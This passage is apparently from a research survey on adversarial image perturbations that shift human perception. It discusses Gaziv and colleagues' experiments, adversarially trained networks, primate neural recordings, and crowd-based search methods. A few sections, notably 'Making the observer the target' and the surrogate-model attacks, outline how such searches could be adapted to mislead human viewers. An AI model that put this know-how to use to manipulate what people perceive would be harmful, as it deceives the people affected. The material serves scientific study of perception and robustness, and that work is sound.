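In a separate online experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 barely disrupted people's answers and had no effect in the targeted direction, which might seem to contradict these results. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw single pictures for 200 milliseconds without a mask and chose among nine animal categories. The perturbations had L2 norms of up to 30, close to the maximum of about 28 in Experiments 2 to 4.

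The two findings are compatible. In the nine-way task, the original animal was always among the options, and a bias of a few points towards another category will rarely stop people from choosing "dog" when they can clearly see one. The paired task doesn't offer the original animal as an answer. Gaziv and colleagues also attacked a single network, while Veerabadran and colleagues used an ensemble and made the perturbations robust to changes in viewing. Measuring how much each difference matters would require an experiment that used the same images in both tasks. The nine-way result is probably the better guide to what people will say when they look at one altered picture and name what it shows.

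Brain imaging gives another reason to expect small perturbations from ordinary networks to have little effect on people. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (2025) used scans of people viewing photographs, focusing on brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Perturbations changed the predicted responses in brain-like ways when the models came from adversarially trained networks, but not from standard ones. The study tested models of brain activity, so it can't rule out a small effect on people's choices.

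Researchers also disagree about what a shared bias would show about human vision. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, beyond simple properties such as brightness and contrast. Reznik and colleagues, discussing adversarially trained networks, argue that transfer can arise from a partial match between two systems and doesn't establish that they draw the same boundaries between categories. This point applies more strongly to ordinary networks, where a two-point bias needs only a slight overlap between the features that raise a network's "elephant" score and those that make a picture seem elephant-like to people, and the two systems could differ in almost every other respect.

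*Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) corrected the credits for an illustration and added missing references. No independent team appears to have repeated Experiments 2 to 4 with new participants and new images, so the estimate of a two-point shift at 2 levels still comes from one group.

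## Stronger effects from adversarially trained networks

Perturbations made on adversarially trained networks change people's answers far more than those made on ordinary networks. In the main experiment, most people stopped naming the animal in the original photograph, and many named the animal the researchers had chosen. With an effect this large, the altered picture may actually show the new animal, in which case naming it would not be a mistake.

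### Training against attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to lower its average loss on labelled photographs. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each photograph within a perturbation budget. Bartoldson and colleagues write this as

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where δ can be any perturbation inside the budget. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of photographs with a few white-box steps, then adjusts the parameters so that the network labels the attacked versions correctly. With ten steps per attack, which is common for CIFAR-10, each round of training costs about nine times as much as usual.

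The weighted-sum classifier from the first section helps illustrate how adversarial training changes a network. A perturbation of 2 levels could shift its score by 11.8 points because it had small weights on every pixel value. With weights of 0.1 on only 1,000 pixel values, the same perturbation would shift the score by at most 0.8 points. Adversarial training therefore makes a network rely less on faint evidence spread over the whole picture and more on strong evidence in a few places, such as the outline of an ear. To alter that evidence, an attacker has to make changes that people are likely to notice too.

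Displaying a network's gradient as a picture makes the difference visible. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the gradients of ordinary networks look like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks follow features such as edges. Repeated gradient steps make the contrast clearer. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) explain in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that using such steps to raise an ordinary network's score for a category usually gives a grainy version of the original picture, while doing the same with an adversarially trained network gives something that resembles the category. They found the same resemblance with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by having it label many noisy copies of a picture and take the most common answer.

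Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that training networks directly to have meaningful-looking gradients made them more robust to attack. However, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that gradients look most meaningful at an intermediate level of robustness and less so beyond it. The paper's explanation is that the models with the most meaningful gradients resist mainly changes that make a picture look unnatural, so they remain sensitive to the ways in which natural pictures differ.

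*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautioned that claims about robust networks matching human vision rested mostly on visualizations, which researchers judged by eye.

### Nine buttons

Gaziv and colleagues tested transfer to human perception on 119 Mechanical Turk workers in 2023. They made the perturbations using four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each starting photograph, they made one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other animal categories in the task. They used no human answers to make the images, so this was a transfer attack.

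The workers did the nine-way task described in the previous section. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose from buttons labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The buttons changed positions on every trial, and workers had no time limit for answering. A session had 130 trials, 100 of them for the main experiment. Ten others showed a blue circle or triangle, which anyone paying attention would name correctly.

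The researchers used the shape trials to estimate each worker's lapse rate γ, the share of trials on which the worker answered at random. They then corrected each observed proportion p̂ with the formula

p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ).

The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, gives an average lapse rate of 4.9%. At that rate, a corrected figure of 60% means about 57.6% of the actual answers named the category, so the correction makes little difference.

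The network trained at a budget of 3 produced the strongest effects. When its untargeted perturbations had an L2 norm of 30, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. With targeted perturbations of the same size, about 60% of answers named the chosen animal. Comparing this with the 11% expected from blind guessing understates the effect, because people made errors on 11.6% of unaltered photographs. If those errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong animals, each would get only about 1.5% of the answers.

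The targeted attack also worked on other starting images. It reached the chosen category 51% of the time with pictures of the same animals from a different source, 55% with miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% with pure noise, although the images made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories. Gaziv and colleagues could also target animals outside the original nine, such as koalas and octopuses, by pushing the network's internal response to a picture towards its average response to 60 photographs of the new animal. This was less effective on average.

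Perturbations from the networks trained at budgets of 1 and 10 had weaker effects on people, which fits the finding that gradients look most meaningful at intermediate robustness. Even the best network was more sensitive than people, who typically needed about twice as large a perturbation to show the same disruption as a second, separately trained network of the same type.

### Comparing the budgets

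Gaziv and colleagues measured perturbations with the L2 norm, while most earlier experiments on people used the L∞ norm. To compare them, one can divide the L2 norm by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An L2 norm of 30 is then an average change of 30/388 of the pixel range, or about 20 levels out of 255.

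Conversely, an L∞ limit of 16 levels allows an L2 norm of at most 16/255 × 388, or about 24. The limit of 28 given earlier for the paired experiments is for 256 × 256 pixel pictures. The table shows the main budgets on the same scale.

| Change to a 224 × 224 picture | L2 norm | Average change, levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ limit of 2, the smallest in the paired experiments | At most 3 | At most 2 |
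| L∞ limit of 4, common in tests of adversarially trained networks | At most 6 | At most 4 |
| L∞ limit of 16, the largest in the paired experiments | At most 24 | At most 16 |
| L2 budget of 30, Gaziv and colleagues | 30 | 20 |
| L∞ limit of 32, the 2018 experiment with brief glimpses | At most 49 | At most 32 |
| Replacing one photograph with another | About 130 | About 85 |
| Replacing a black picture with a white one | 388 | 255 |

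Gaziv and colleagues call an L2 norm of 30 low, but norms up to 3 are typical in studies of adversarial attacks, according to their project page. They chose 30 because random noise of that size raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The size of the perturbations can't explain why the adversarially trained network did so much better than the ordinary one, because both had the same limit on the norm and started from the same photographs.

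### Why ordinary networks seemed to have no effect

As the previous section explained, the ordinary network's lack of a targeted effect in the nine-button task is compatible with the small bias in paired comparisons. A simple model of perception puts numbers on this. Suppose that each picture gives the observer a noisy impression of how cat-like it is, and that a perturbation shifts this impression by d standard deviations of the noise. In a paired comparison, the proportion of predicted choices is

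p = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people make the predicted choice 56% of the time, d is about 0.21.

Now suppose that people answer "cat" in the nine-button task whenever the impression passes some threshold. If they call an unaltered dog a cat 1.5% of the time, the threshold lies about 2.18 standard deviations above the average impression. The same shift of 0.21 would raise the proportion of "cat" answers to

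Φ(−2.18 + 0.21) ≈ 2.4%.

An experiment of this size could easily miss a rise of one percentage point. Getting 60% "cat" answers would take a shift of about 2.4 standard deviations, which is eleven times as large. This comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different pictures and the 56% is an average over budgets much smaller than 30.

### A mistake or a different picture

Suppose a perturbation with an L2 norm of 30 makes most people call a photograph of a dog a bird. If someone had painted a bird over the dog, viewers would be right to say "bird". The perturbation may have done much the same thing with a smaller change to the image.

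Two results from Gaziv and colleagues seem to count against this. First, random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Second, they blended the starting photograph with one from the target category until the change reached the budget. Two photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 norm, so a change of 30 gives a blend of roughly 23% bird and 77% dog. People chose the target category no more often for these blends than for unaltered pictures.

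Both results show that the adversarially trained network uses its budget efficiently, but they don't show that the picture still depicts a dog. Random noise doesn't draw anything, and blending uses most of the budget on irrelevant things such as the background of the second photograph. Someone drawing a bird would concentrate on the bird. An L2 norm of 30 means that the squared changes add up to 900 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is enough to change every value in an 87-by-87-pixel patch by 51 levels out of 255. Such a patch covers about 15% of the picture, easily enough for a recognisable bird.

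The distance of 130 between photographs is no better a test. Much of it comes from differences in background, lighting and position, so two photographs of the same dog could also be very far apart. A distance of 30 is short by comparison, but a change of that size can still replace the part of the picture that shows the dog.

The supplement reports that untargeted perturbations with an L2 norm of 20 disrupted people's answers about equally at exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds. This is some evidence for the changed-picture explanation, because a longer look should have helped if people had misread a brief glimpse. However, 800 milliseconds is too short for a careful inspection, and some visual illusions persist however long a person looks.

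Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem while trying to make networks more robust. Their best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures under attack with an L∞ budget of 8 levels. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled those pictures. The researchers considered a picture valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. For about 280 of them (39%), the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong label.

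The researchers concluded that the attack had changed what these pictures showed, and that it was unfair to mark a network wrong for giving the same answer as people. Removing the invalid pictures raised their network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. Yet they write in a caption in the same paper that such attacks reveal "brittleness in human visual perception". The labels are consistent with both descriptions, because someone who mistakes a dog for a bird gives the same answer as someone who correctly sees that the picture now shows a bird.

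This was a small study, and its raters knew what the project was about. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and high, so recognizing an object may depend on a few dozen pixels. Still, no pixel value changed by more than 8 levels, less than half the average change in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. A small budget therefore doesn't guarantee that the original label still fits.

The strongest results at an L2 norm of 30 are better explained by a real change in the picture than by a mistake on the viewer's part. The usual way to find out what a picture shows is to ask people, and when 90% of answers no longer name a dog, there is little reason to insist that it is a picture of a dog. The case that viewers are mistaken is stronger at smaller budgets, where most people probably still see the original animal and only a minority change their answers. For the best network, Gaziv and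 colleagues reported that the chosen category first received more than 10% of answers at a budget of about 9, an average change of about 6 levels.

Researchers could separate the two explanations more directly by showing people the altered picture with no time limit, letting them answer "dog", "bird", "both" or "neither", and then showing them the original beside it. Anyone who withdrew the answer "bird" after a closer look would have been misled. People could not use the nine buttons to report a dog with some bird-like markings.

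### Changes in the brain

Recordings from monkeys show that perturbations can strongly change activity in the visual system even when the picture looks almost the same. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) studied three macaques with electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded responses to natural images, typically at about ten sites. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to create perturbations for new photographs. They designed these to raise activity at chosen sites, or in a chosen pattern across sites, without changing the rest of the recorded activity. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered photographs.

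Across four experiments with chosen patterns, activity moved in the intended direction by about 2.7 standard deviations of the normal response. This is a large change, since a range of about four standard deviations covers nearly all of a site's ordinary activity. The intended change was about 2.6 times as large as the unintended change. The network had predicted an even larger and more precise effect, so it was an imperfect model of the monkeys' brains.

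The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they based this on their own visual impression and did not test whether the monkeys saw anything different. They suggest that many patterns of activity in this part of the brain may correspond to the same perception. If so, a perturbation could change the activity substantially without changing what anyone sees.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested models of human brain activity in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*. When they used adversarially trained networks to raise the predicted response of an area that responds to faces, the pictures became more face-like, and the perturbations also affected the predictions of other networks. With ordinary networks, tiny changes were enough to raise the predicted response, but these changes had no visible meaning and rarely transferred to other networks.

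### Where people and robust networks disagree

A network that can find changes that matter to people does not necessarily sort pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with the images mentioned in the first section, which they designed to divide pairs of adversarially trained networks. They gave each network a different target, for example "lion" for one and "race car" for the other, and minimised

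−log f₁(lion | x) − log f₂(race car | x),

which is low only when each network is confident of its own target. The search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a program that generates pictures, so the results contained object-like shapes instead of static. Participants then chose between the two targets.

Each of the four networks matched individual participants' answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority answer of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time. Even when all ten people who judged an image gave the same answer, the networks matched it no more often than chance.

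The four scores have to average 50% by design, because every answer agrees with exactly one of the two networks. The result is still informative because no network scored well above the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated answers for a case where one network did match people's preferences, that network agreed with the simulated answers 85.5 to 87.9% of the time on its own images.

Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which were not used to make the images, provide a fairer measure of the general mismatch between networks and people. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people more often.

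These findings are compatible with the large effects that Gaziv and colleagues measured. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of natural photographs. Gaziv and colleagues started from a picture and went beyond the distance used in training, but only about a quarter of the way to a typical second photograph. Reznik and colleagues let their search reach any image the generator could produce, and looked specifically for disagreement.

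The type of adversarial training may also matter. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained with an L∞ budget of 4 levels, but the strongest effects on people came from L2 training. Gaziv and colleagues report that targeted perturbations from their L∞-trained networks were significantly weaker. Nobody has yet run the disagreement test on the L2-trained network that affected people most.

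Agreement between people is also limited. Gaziv and colleagues do not determine which perturbations would work on everyone and which would work only on some people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) explores this difference using images near networks' decision boundaries.

### Perturbations that help people learn

The same method can make a picture easier to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to alter pictures so that the score for the correct category rose, instead of the score for a wrong one. The team included Gaziv and DiCarlo, so the paper extends the 2023 work more than it independently checks it.

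In the first experiment, 62 online participants saw animal pictures for 17 milliseconds each and chose among 16 categories. Their accuracy rose from 75% on the original pictures to 84% on pictures enhanced with an L2 budget of 20, which changes pixel values by about 13 levels on average. Three standard image-enhancement tools had no significant effect on accuracy, although they changed the pictures more.

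The researchers then taught beginners to tell apart four species of moth, four types of skin lesion, or two types of colon tissue. One group trained on randomly chosen, unaltered pictures. The other started with easy pictures that the network had enhanced, then moved in steps to harder pictures with less enhancement. Both groups had the same number of training trials and took a final test on unaltered pictures.

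| Final test | Guessing | Ordinary training | Enhanced pictures only | Enhanced and easier pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 25% | 47% | 58% | 60% |
| Skin lesions | 25% | 38% | 45% | 47% |

The full method also shortened training by 20 to 23% across the three tasks. The paper's headline gains of 33 to 72% are increases in the margin above guessing, so they look larger than the differences in the table. Choosing easier pictures without enhancing them also helped, but combining the two techniques did not significantly improve accuracy over the better one alone.

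In the final test, people who had trained on enhanced pictures did better on unmodified ones, so they must have learned something that also holds for real moths and skin lesions. For example, the network enlarged the distinctive wing spots of one moth species. The improvement is hard to explain if adversarially trained networks only add patterns that happen to influence people's answers.

Enhancement can also change what a picture shows. In one photograph of an antelope, it blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind it. With large perturbation budgets, harmless moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, which made them easier to tell from melanoma but hid much of the variety doctors see in real patients.

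## Searching for misleading images with people's answers

Researchers can use people's answers to search for misleading pictures as well as to test finished ones. In a direct search, each answer helps determine which picture someone sees next. In an indirect search, researchers train a surrogate model on people's answers or recordings of brain activity to imitate the observer, then use the model's gradients to find pictures that mislead it.

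Psychologists developed most of the direct methods in order to learn what people have in mind when they think of a cat or a happy face, not to cause mistakes. These methods are still useful models for an attack because they have to work with noisy answers from many people who each give only a few.

### Sorting noise by the answer

The simplest method doesn't adapt to the answers at all. To make a classification image, an experimenter covers pictures from two categories, A and B, with random noise and asks observers which category each picture shows. Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*, give the formula

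(n_AA + n_BA) − (n_AB + n_BB),

where n_AB is the average noise on trials where the picture showed A and the observer answered B, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The result is itself a picture, with high values wherever extra brightness pushed people towards answering A. HopSkipJump estimates its direction in nearly the same way.

In principle, a faint copy of this picture could work as a perturbation that makes people answer A more often. But estimating the picture takes very many trials, because most random noise barely affects what people see and the experimenter never uses early answers to choose better noise.

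### Passing a chain from worker to worker

Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, which Sanborn and Griffiths introduced in 2007, does use earlier answers. A Markov chain is a sequence in which each step depends only on the current state. In this case the state is a picture, and a search for what people regard as a cat runs as follows:

1. Start with any picture, x.
2. Change it at random to make a proposed picture, x*.
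3. Ask an observer which of the two is the better example of a cat.
4. Make the chosen picture the current one and return to step 2.

Let π(x) measure how strongly the observer associates picture x with "cat". The method assumes that the observer accepts the proposal with probability

A(x*; x) = π(x*) / [π(x) + π(x*)],

which is known as the Barker acceptance rule. If the proposed picture is three times as good a cat as the current one, the observer picks it 75% of the time.

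This rule makes the chain visit each picture in proportion to π, provided that proposals are symmetric, meaning that a step from x to x* is as likely to be proposed as the reverse. Multiplying both sides by π(x) gives π(x)π(x*) / [π(x) + π(x*)], which stays the same if x and x* swap places. When the chain visits pictures in proportion to π, moves from x to x* are therefore as common as moves back, so the proportions remain stable.

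It may seem odd to assume that people choose a clearly worse cat a quarter of the time. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, explain this by supposing that people always pick the picture that seems better but judge each one with some random error. For a common type of error, the probability of choosing picture 1 over picture 2 is

1 / [1 + exp(−γ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))],

where ℓ is a picture's true value to the observer and γ is larger when judgments are more consistent. If ℓ is the logarithm of the picture's probability under the category, this becomes the Barker rule with that probability raised to the power γ. For the cat that is three times as good, γ = 1 gives 75%, and γ = 2 gives 90%.

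This method therefore allows for inconsistent answers that would ruin a bisection search. Such an answer moves the chain to a worse picture for a while, but later answers can bring it back. Noisier observers do make the chain wander more widely.

Peterson and colleagues ran such chains on Mechanical Turk. They changed the input of a generative network, which turns a short list of numbers into a picture. A small change to that list might turn a head or widen a smile. They argue that random changes to pixels would almost never alter a picture meaningfully.

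Each worker made 64 choices in about five minutes, switching between several chains and categories. The next worker continued each chain from where the last one had stopped. If any picture failed to load, the researchers discarded that worker's data and recruited someone else to start from the same point. Most proposals were small steps that refined the current picture, but some were large jumps that could take the chain to a very different one.

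In the first experiment, 50 workers made 3,200 choices between faces for the categories male, female, happy and sad. Another group compared two unrelated random faces on every trial, as in a classification-image study. The average "happy" face from the chains had a full smile, while the average from the random comparisons barely showed any teeth. New participants strongly preferred the averages from the chains, even after the researchers doubled the number of random comparisons.

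A larger experiment used a generator trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, with pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. In it, 650 workers made 41,600 choices for ten categories, including bottle, bird and landscape. To check the results, Peterson and colleagues assigned each real photograph to the category whose average it most resembled in the network's internal description. The assignments were right 42% of the time for one set of five categories and 37% for the other, compared with 26% and 30% for averages from random comparisons and 20% for guessing. The chains did much better than random comparisons on people and televisions but worse on cars, and they identified only 1% of the fish.

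These chains searched for good examples of a category and did not have to stay close to an original photograph. An attacker could add a perturbation budget by rejecting any proposal outside it, but small perturbations would make the chain inefficient. In the paired experiment with perturbations of 2 levels, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. By the Barker rule, that picture's π is only 0.52/0.48 ≈ 1.08 times the other picture's. A chain moving between the two would spend only 52% of its time on the predicted picture, so its final position would reveal almost nothing about which picture is better.

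### Setting one slider at a time

A choice between two pictures carries at most one bit of information. Gibbs sampling with people gets more from each answer by using a slider. The participant moves the slider to change one of the numbers that describe the picture, watches the picture change, and stops where it best fits the category. In the next step, that number stays fixed and the slider changes another. After the last number, the process returns to the first.

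Under the same assumptions about random error, the probability of stopping at position a is

exp(γℓ(a)) / Σ_b exp(γℓ(b)),

where the sum covers every position on the slider. With very consistent observers, nearly all the probability falls on the best position, so the method becomes an ordinary search for the best picture. Researchers can move towards this by having several people set the same slider and passing on the average.

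Harrison and colleagues compared the methods on colours, which take only three numbers to describe. On Mechanical Turk, 422 participants searched for the colours of eight words, such as "lavender" and "eggshell". Other participants rated the results. Sliders produced better colours in fewer steps than paired choices did, and averaging ten settings at each step improved the colours further. The advantage remained after the researchers allowed for the extra time a slider takes.

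They then tried faces made by StyleGAN, a generative network, using ten numbers that capture the faces' main patterns of variation. With 293 participants, they ran three chains for each of six adjectives, including "serious" and "trustworthy", and averaged five settings at every step. One pass through the ten numbers, which took only 50 answers per chain, was enough to produce faces that other people rated as good matches for the adjectives.

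The efficiency comes largely from the small search space. One pass through the 150,528 values of the elephant photograph, with five answers for each, would take 752,640 answers, and nobody could see what most of the sliders did. The search space also limits which images the method can produce. White faces were common in the output, and the researchers found that biases in StyleGAN's training photographs probably contributed.

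A search for perturbations could let each slider control the strength of one broad pattern added to the elephant image, from −ε to +ε. If a pattern had little effect, participants would set its slider almost at random, and the average setting would be near zero. The sign of that average would still be weak evidence of whether to add or subtract the pattern. However, participants would be comparing pictures as they watched the elephant change, so a good slider setting wouldn't show that someone who saw only the final image would misidentify it.

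### Estimating a slope from comparisons

People can also stand in for the model in natural evolution strategies (NES) by comparing the two versions in each pair. *HumanGAN* (2019) did this with speech. A listener hears two slightly altered versions of a sound, x + Δx and x − Δx, and rates how much more natural one is than the other. The researchers used these ratings to estimate the slope and train a generative network. They could calculate exactly how the network's parameters affect the sound, but they had to estimate how the sound affects a listener's rating.

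*HumanACGAN* (2021) added a second rating of how well each version fits a chosen speech sound. This is closer to a targeted attack, because the listeners' answers move the sound towards a category. The goal in both studies, though, was to produce sound that people would accept, not sound they would mishear.

The method depends on listeners noticing a difference. *HumanDiffusion* (2023) points out that when sounds are very far from anything acceptable, people can't tell which of two versions is better, so the estimated slope becomes inaccurate. Small perturbations of an ordinary photograph create a similar difficulty because both versions look the same. Increasing Δx would help people answer, but the slope measured over that wider region may no longer describe the effect of a small change.

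### Picking the best of a batch

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, put people directly inside a search for adversarial examples. They used covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), a search method that repeatedly generates a batch of candidates and learns from the best ones. It keeps three things: a mean picture μ, a step size s, and a covariance matrix C, which records which pixels should change together and by how much. Each round works as follows:

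1. Draw L pictures around the mean, xᵢ = μ + s·zᵢ, where each zᵢ is a random pattern with covariance C.
2. Send them to the network and hide every picture that it still labels as it labelled the original.
3. Show the remaining pictures beside the original and ask the person to pick the K most similar to it.
4. Move the mean to a weighted average of the chosen pictures.
5. Adjust C so that the directions leading to those pictures become more likely in the next batch.
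6. Increase the step size if recent moves of the mean have pointed the same way, and reduce it if they have tended to cancel out.

In the last round, the person picks the single best picture. They never have to score the pictures for similarity or rank the ones they chose, which makes the task much easier than rating each picture.

In one version, the search could change every pixel of small pictures from CIFAR-10. The person chose two pictures out of four in each of 180 rounds. There are six ways to choose two from four, so each answer provides at most 2.6 bits of information, or about 465 bits over the whole search. These pictures have 1,024 pixels, so the person could only have guided the changes roughly. The search also relied heavily on the network's labels to discard every candidate that failed to fool the network.

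Another version adjusted only three numbers, the darkening factors for red, green and blue. Three rounds of choosing five pictures out of 20 were enough. Salamati and colleagues thought the results looked closer to the originals than those of a search that measured similarity with the L1 norm, the sum of the pixel changes. They describe this as a subjective judgment.

They also tested whether different people would guide the search in the same way. Twenty students and researchers each saw ten original pictures, with up to 20 altered versions of each, and picked the five versions closest to each original. On average, each person's picks differed from the group's by about 0.7 of a picture, while picks based on the L1 norm differed by about 1.2. Some of this agreement may have come from having fewer options, because people saw only the altered versions that fooled the network.

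The method also worked against networks trained to resist changes within an L∞ limit. At the smallest limit, the search by Salamati and colleagues fooled such a network on 46.7% of the test digits, while the fast gradient sign method fooled it on none. The comparison is uneven because the gradient attack had to stay within the limit, while the search only had to keep the digits readable to people.

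### Making the observer the target

In all of these searches by Salamati and colleagues, people judged similarity and a network made the mistake. They left open whether the approach would work for examples that fool both people and machines. To mislead the observer instead, an attacker would have to exchange the two roles and change several other parts of the method:

- The computer keeps every candidate within the perturbation budget, so no one has to judge similarity.
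- Observers pick the pictures that look most like a clock. Hiding every picture that people still call an elephant would leave nothing to choose from, because early candidates would not fool anyone.
- Many people contribute to each round, to limit noise and familiarity with the elephant.
- New observers, who have never seen the original, name the finished pictures and an equally strong set of control pictures.

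The first batch would be the hardest. In the weighted-sum example, a random perturbation was about 388 times less effective than one with every sign aligned. If human vision behaved like that sum, and the network-made perturbations of 2 levels were perfectly aligned with it, a random perturbation would shift people's choices by about 0.005 percentage points instead of two. Human vision is certainly more complicated, but the estimate shows why a crowd could not start from random pixels. CMA-ES would also need a covariance matrix with about 11 billion different entries for a 224 × 224 colour picture. A practical search would have to use far fewer numbers, such as the strengths of ten or twenty patterns.

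### Attacking a model of the observer

An indirect search avoids this difficult start because a surrogate's gradients give a useful direction immediately. Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogates on a commercial service's labels, and the same method can work with any record of an observer's responses. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, used recordings from a macaque.

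They had measured the responses of 22 neurons to about 1,000 pictures. The neurons were in a part of the brain that responds strongly to faces. To imitate these neurons, they fitted a weighted sum of a ResNet-101's late features to each neuron's responses. The paper gives two figures for the fit that don't obviously agree. According to the results section, the model explained about 40% of the variation in responses to new pictures, but the methods section gives an average correlation of 0.4, which would normally mean it explained 16%.

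The attack then changed a human face until the model predicted the average neural response to monkey faces. It minimised

‖M(x′) − P‖² + V(x′),

where M(x′) is the list of 22 predicted responses, P is the average response to monkey faces, and V penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Limits on the average change ranged from about 14 to 28 levels out of 255.

Mechanical Turk workers saw each grey-scale picture for at least a second, with no mask, and answered "human face" or "monkey face". Half of the pictures were unaltered, and the researchers kept only participants who classified more than 95% of those correctly. At the largest budget, workers called 64% of the altered human faces monkeys. With blurring, noise and other general damage of the same size, the figure was 14% at most. Pictures made to fool an ensemble of 14 ordinary networks had little effect.

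This result meets more of the conditions for a real mistake than the choices between two omelettes did, because people could give the true answer and normally did for clean pictures. However, the changes were large, using about the same budget as a half-and-half blend of a human face with the most similar of 250 monkey faces. The blend produced "monkey" answers less often, so the model used the budget better, but the faces it altered may also have contained real monkey features.

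Blending in a suitable human face worked better than the neural model for making monkey faces look human or random noise look like a face. To change half of people's answers, the best methods had to alter the pictures by an average of about 27 levels for human faces, 23 for monkey faces and, by extrapolation, 8 for noise. Ordinary networks changed their answers at about 1.4 levels for human faces and 2.1 for monkey faces, although Yuan and colleagues note that it is much easier to optimise pictures against a network than against a brain.

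The neurons may not explain the 64%, even though the pictures from ordinary networks did poorly, because the two attacks also differed in what they tried to change. The ensemble attack targeted the networks' final labels, while the neural attack targeted features one stage earlier. A fairer test would fit the same features to something other than neurons and see whether the effect disappeared.

Surrogate models fitted only to ordinary pictures also predicted the neurons' responses to altered pictures poorly, and the attack relied on those predictions. Recording responses to the altered pictures, refitting the model and attacking again should help. Guo and colleagues also attacked monkeys' neurons, and found them about as easy to disturb as adversarially trained networks. Neither result shows how much refitting the model in this way would improve an attack on people's answers.

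The indirect approach also applies outside vision. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (Dezfouli and colleagues, 2020) concerns people's choices in games, where the attacker tries to influence what a person does next rather than what they see.

### Steering two people apart

Yuan and colleagues showed everyone pictures produced with one model. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used handwritten digits to fit networks to a whole group of people and then to individuals.

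The researchers used a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by gradually removing noise, to make 20,000 ambiguous digits. They guided it towards digits that two classifiers would label differently, for instance as a 3 and a 7, or that a single classifier would rate as equally likely to be either. Online participants then chose a digit from 0 to 9 for each picture they saw. After excluding 154 of the 400 participants for failing attention checks, the researchers had 116,715 answers from the remaining 246.

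In nearly 80% of the pictures, at least four-fifths of the answers named one of the two intended digits. The researchers counted a picture as dividing people if each of those digits also received at least 10% of the answers. With about six answers per picture, a single answer was enough for a digit to reach 10%, so this is a weak test of whether a picture divides opinion.

Training on the group's answers raised the networks' accuracy at predicting people's choices by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's answers, about 470 on average, added another 5 points for that person. This individual training improved predictions for 241 of the 246 participants. People therefore disagreed partly because of stable habits that a network could learn, and partly because of random error. The group training also made the networks better at predicting which pictures people would disagree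 about. For one type of network, the correlation between its uncertainty and the spread of people's answers rose from 0.08 to 0.74.

The final experiment used those habits to steer people's answers. Eighteen participants each judged about 500 digits in a laboratory, and the researchers fitted a separate network to each person's answers. The researchers then formed 18 pairs of participants, with each person in two pairs. For each pair, they generated about 180 new digits, designed so that one person's network would classify a digit as "3", for example, and the other's would classify it as "7". Both people then judged the new digits.

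The two people gave the two intended digits, in either order, about 3 percentage points more often than with the first set of pictures. Among those cases, the share in which each person gave the digit meant for them rose by about 12 points. If that share had been 50% before, it would now be about 62%. Wei and colleagues reported significant improvements on both measures, although the personal networks still predicted people's answers far less accurately than ordinary classifiers identify ordinary digits.

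These digits are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because they have no original picture, perturbation budget or correct answer. Someone who reads an ambiguous shape as a 3 hasn't made a mistake. But the experiment does show that a few hundred answers from one person are enough to influence that person's later reports. Reznik and colleagues had described targeting a single observer as experimentally difficult, and this result partly addresses that difficulty for pictures that are already ambiguous.

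### What each route can find

The studies differ in what their searches could change and what information they used to guide them.

| Study | Route | What the search could change | Information used | Intended to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues, objects | Direct | A generator's input | 41,600 choices for ten categories | No one |
| Harrison and colleagues, faces | Direct | Ten numbers describing a face | About 4,500 slider settings for six adjectives | No one |
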